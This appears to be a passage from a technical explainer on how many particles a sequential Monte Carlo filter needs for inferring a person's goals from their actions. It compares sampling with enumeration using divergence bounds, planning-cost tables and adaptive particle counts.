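$$D = \underbrace{\sum_g \pi(g) \log \frac{\pi(g)}{Q(g)}}_{\text{goals}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_g \pi(g) \sum_p \pi(p \mid g) \log \frac{\pi(p \mid g)}{Q(p \mid g)}}_{\text{plans}}.$$

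The number of draws is $e^D$, so adding the goal and plan parts of $D$ multiplies their sample sizes. With 500 equally likely goals and one fitting plan in 80, the goal part is $\log 500$, the plan part is $\log 80$, and $e^D$ is 500 × 80 = 40,000. That many draws would include at least one fit 63 per cent of the time, and three times as many would do so 95 per cent of the time.

The split helps explain the large differences between the budgets in the first table. The 2021 study had at most five goals, but its particles contained plans and random slips, so it needed many particles per goal. Open-ended SIPS has no plan part because its particles contain only words. Its proposals also kept the goal part small, so it could use far fewer particles than there were words.

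One weakness of the formula is that it averages over the posterior. On a garden path the true goal may have only 2 per cent of the posterior, and a proposal that neglects it adds little to $D$. An observer who wants to keep such a goal needs the divergence for that goal alone. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, study the equivalent problem of estimating the probability of a rare event. If $q$ is the probability of the event under the proposal, a step in one of their proofs gives

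$$D_{\text{event}} = \log \frac{1}{q} + D_{\text{within}}.$$

If the event is "the person wants the blue gem", the program needs about $(1/q)\,e^{D_{\text{within}}}$ draws. The factor $1/q$ accounts for drawing the goal, and $e^{D_{\text{within}}}$ accounts for getting its plans right. Neither factor depends on how probable the goal currently looks.

Beh and colleagues also find an exact condition that fills a gap left by Chatterjee and Diaconis. The estimate is reliable if and only if the number of draws is much larger than the ratio of target to proposal at a typical guess from the target. Because $D$ averages the logarithm of this ratio, it can give a different answer if a few untypical guesses have enormous ratios.

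These results all concern a single round of independent draws, so they are only a guide for a filter that resamples and rejuvenates. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends either drawing more samples or reducing the divergence by tempering, which introduces the evidence gradually. When the person does something surprising, the program can weight the particles by the square root of the new observation's probability, resample and rejuvenate them, and then weight the resulting particles the same way.

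### What a good proposal buys

Suppose that a program looks at the scene and proposes the true goal 5 per cent of the time. Two draws at each of ten steps then find it with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Six draws per step raise this to 95 per cent, for a total of 60 draws, compared with 1,500 from a flat prior over 500 goals. However, finding the goal at the tenth step may be too late to help the person, and the goal must also survive resampling once the program has found it.

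The 60 draws would be enough for 500 possible goals or 500,000, as long as the proposal still gives the true goal a probability of 5 per cent. Enumeration would take a thousand times as long with the larger set. Ten different lettered blocks can form about 1.8 million eight-letter sequences, but a proposal that strongly favours real words rarely samples the others. The number of plausible goals therefore determines how many particles the filter needs. If about 20 goals are plausible and the proposal weights them equally, each gets 5 per cent.

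The advantage disappears when the person wants something to which the proposal gives a low probability. Suppose a word has a posterior probability of 50 per cent but the proposal draws it only once in a thousand times. With 50 draws, about 95 per cent of runs miss the word and give it a probability of zero. Most of the remaining runs draw it once, and dividing by the proposal probability gives that particle about 95 per cent of the total weight. Hardly any run comes close to the correct answer of 50 per cent, and the average over many runs is about 5 per cent.

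"Chump" was a word of this kind in the 2024 study. If the proposal had given it a probability of 0.1 per cent (an invented figure) after each of the first eleven actions, the chance of drawing it at least once would have been 2 per cent with two draws per action and 42 per cent with 50.

If the proposal gives the true goal zero probability, no number of particles can find it. Drawing one particle in ten at random from the full list of 500 goals prevents this, and if a good proposal gives the goal a 5 per cent probability, lowers that only to about 4.5 per cent. But a goal that can only come from these random draws has a 1 in 5,000 chance per particle, so the program would need about 15,000 particles for a 95 per cent chance of including it.

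### Counting the planning

Counting particles alone can be misleading, since most of the computation goes into planning. Enumeration needs $G \times B \times T$ units of search for $G$ goals, a budget of $B$ and $T$ steps. Open-ended SIPS has to replay the whole record for every new proposal. If it makes $N$ proposals after each action and keeps at most $N$ words between actions, it needs up to

$$N \times B \times \left[\frac{T(T+1)}{2} + (T-1)\right]$$

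units, where the first term in the brackets is for replaying the past and the second for updating the words it kept. The next table works this out for 12 actions and a budget of 100, without any reuse of earlier results. Five proposals after each of the 12 actions make 60 in total, enough for a 95 per cent chance of drawing a goal that the proposal gives 5 per cent.

| Possible goals | Enumeration | 5 proposals per action | 50 proposals per action |
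|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24,000 | 44,500 | 445,000 |
| 500 | 600,000 | 44,500 | 445,000 |
| 10,000 | 12,000,000 | 44,500 | 445,000 |

With five proposals per action, sampling starts to take less computation than enumeration at about 37 goals, and with 50 proposals, at about 370. Longer walks favor enumeration because there is more to replay. If the program saves and reuses results, it never searches twice for the same word at the same step, so it can't do more searches than enumeration, even if it eventually proposes every word.

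The original SIPS instead saves computation through shallow planning within each particle. Across the four domains in the 2020 tests, it examined between 48 and 70 states per particle over a whole sequence, less than two searches of average length would examine. It uses a fixed number of particles per goal, so the total number of particles still grows with the number of goals. It examined about 2,100 states per sequence in the maze, with three goals, and about 13,300 in Intrusion Detection, with 20, or 6.3 times as many states for 6.7 times as many goals.

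### Goals that combine

The number of possible goals can also grow exponentially. Someone cooking may want to use up the spinach, avoid washing another pan and finish before eight. If a person may or may not have each of $k$ such aims, there are $2^k$ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten aims and more than a million for twenty. Enumeration time is proportional to the number of combinations, so enumeration is fast only when there are few of them.

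Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2013) conclude in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* that finding the most probable combination of goals in Bayesian inverse planning is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. People infer goals quickly, so either they don't solve the general problem or the cases they meet are easier. According to the analysis, inference is hard when many goals may influence the actions at once, but becomes feasible when the most probable combination has a high probability.

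This result also applies to sampling. If a program flips a coin to decide whether to include each of twenty aims, it proposes the right combination about once in a million attempts, even when the evidence clearly favors that combination. The program therefore needs to use the evidence when it makes proposals. Sometimes the problem separates, for example when each action bears on only one aim. The observer can then consider the aims one at a time, which takes 40 evaluations instead of a million. Cooking problems usually don't separate, because a single choice of pan can serve several aims.

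### Letting the number change

A filter can adjust its number of particles as it runs. In KLD-sampling, which Dieter Fox introduced in 2001 for robots that estimate their own location, the program divides the possibilities into bins and keeps drawing particles until it has

$$n = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\chi^2_{k-1,\,0.95}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of bins that contain at least one particle, $\varepsilon$ is the largest divergence the user will accept between the estimated and true distributions, and $\chi^2_{k-1,\,0.95}$ is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With one bin per gem and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the program draws 60 particles when all three gems have particles and 38 when only two do. With twenty goals, it draws about 300.

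This works well for a robot that starts out lost and gradually becomes sure of its location. It has a serious flaw for goals, because the formula only counts goals that have particles. In the example with thirty particles, only yellow remained after the garden path. The formula would then give zero, and the program would fall back on the minimum the user had set, just when it needed to look for other goals. The coverage rule of Fu and colleagues has a similar limit with goals that the language model never suggests.

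Elvira, Míguez and Djurić (2016) base the decision on predictions instead. Their program uses its particles to simulate the next observation many times and records where the real observation ranks among the simulated ones. The ranks are spread evenly over time when the filter is working, so the program adds particles when the ranks are uneven. These ranks could reveal that the true goal is missing from the particles, because few yellow particles predict that someone will pick up the blue gem's key. But one odd rank is weak evidence, so the program needs several observations before it reacts. It should also draw the added particles from a fresh proposal, since more copies of the yellow particles would make the same wrong predictions.

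Checks based on weights alone can miss the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest monitoring the largest particle's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs, and drawing more particles until that average is small. They also give an example where this fails. In a version of that example with 500 goals, the posterior gives one goal a probability of about 50 per cent and divides the rest evenly among the others. A program that makes 50 draws from a uniform proposal misses the important goal 90 per cent of the time. When it does, all 50 weights are equal, the largest share is 2 per cent, and the effective sample size is 50.

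### When to enumerate

With a few dozen goals or fewer, enumerating them is usually better than sampling if the program can compute the probability of each action without sampling plans. Enumeration takes about as much planning as sampling, or less, and its answer doesn't vary between runs. It is also better when missing a rare goal would have serious consequences and there is time to check every goal.

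If the list of goals is short but the plans are hidden, the program can enumerate the goals and sample only the plans. It gives each gem its own filter of thirty particles and resamples within each filter, so yellow particles never replace blue ones. At each step, the average weight in a filter before normalising estimates how probable the new observation is if that gem is the goal. Multiplying these averages together and then by the prior gives the gem's relative probability. This takes about as much planning as one filter of ninety particles. A gem can still get too low a probability if none of its thirty plans fit, but it stays in the comparison, and its probability can recover when the person turns back.

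Sampling goals is worthwhile when the list is long, a good proposal is available and the answer has to come quickly. In the 2024 tests with the more accurate planner, enumeration took 38 seconds per action, too long for an assistant to keep up with someone stacking blocks. Open-ended SIPS took 4.7 seconds with 50 particles and a third of a second with two.
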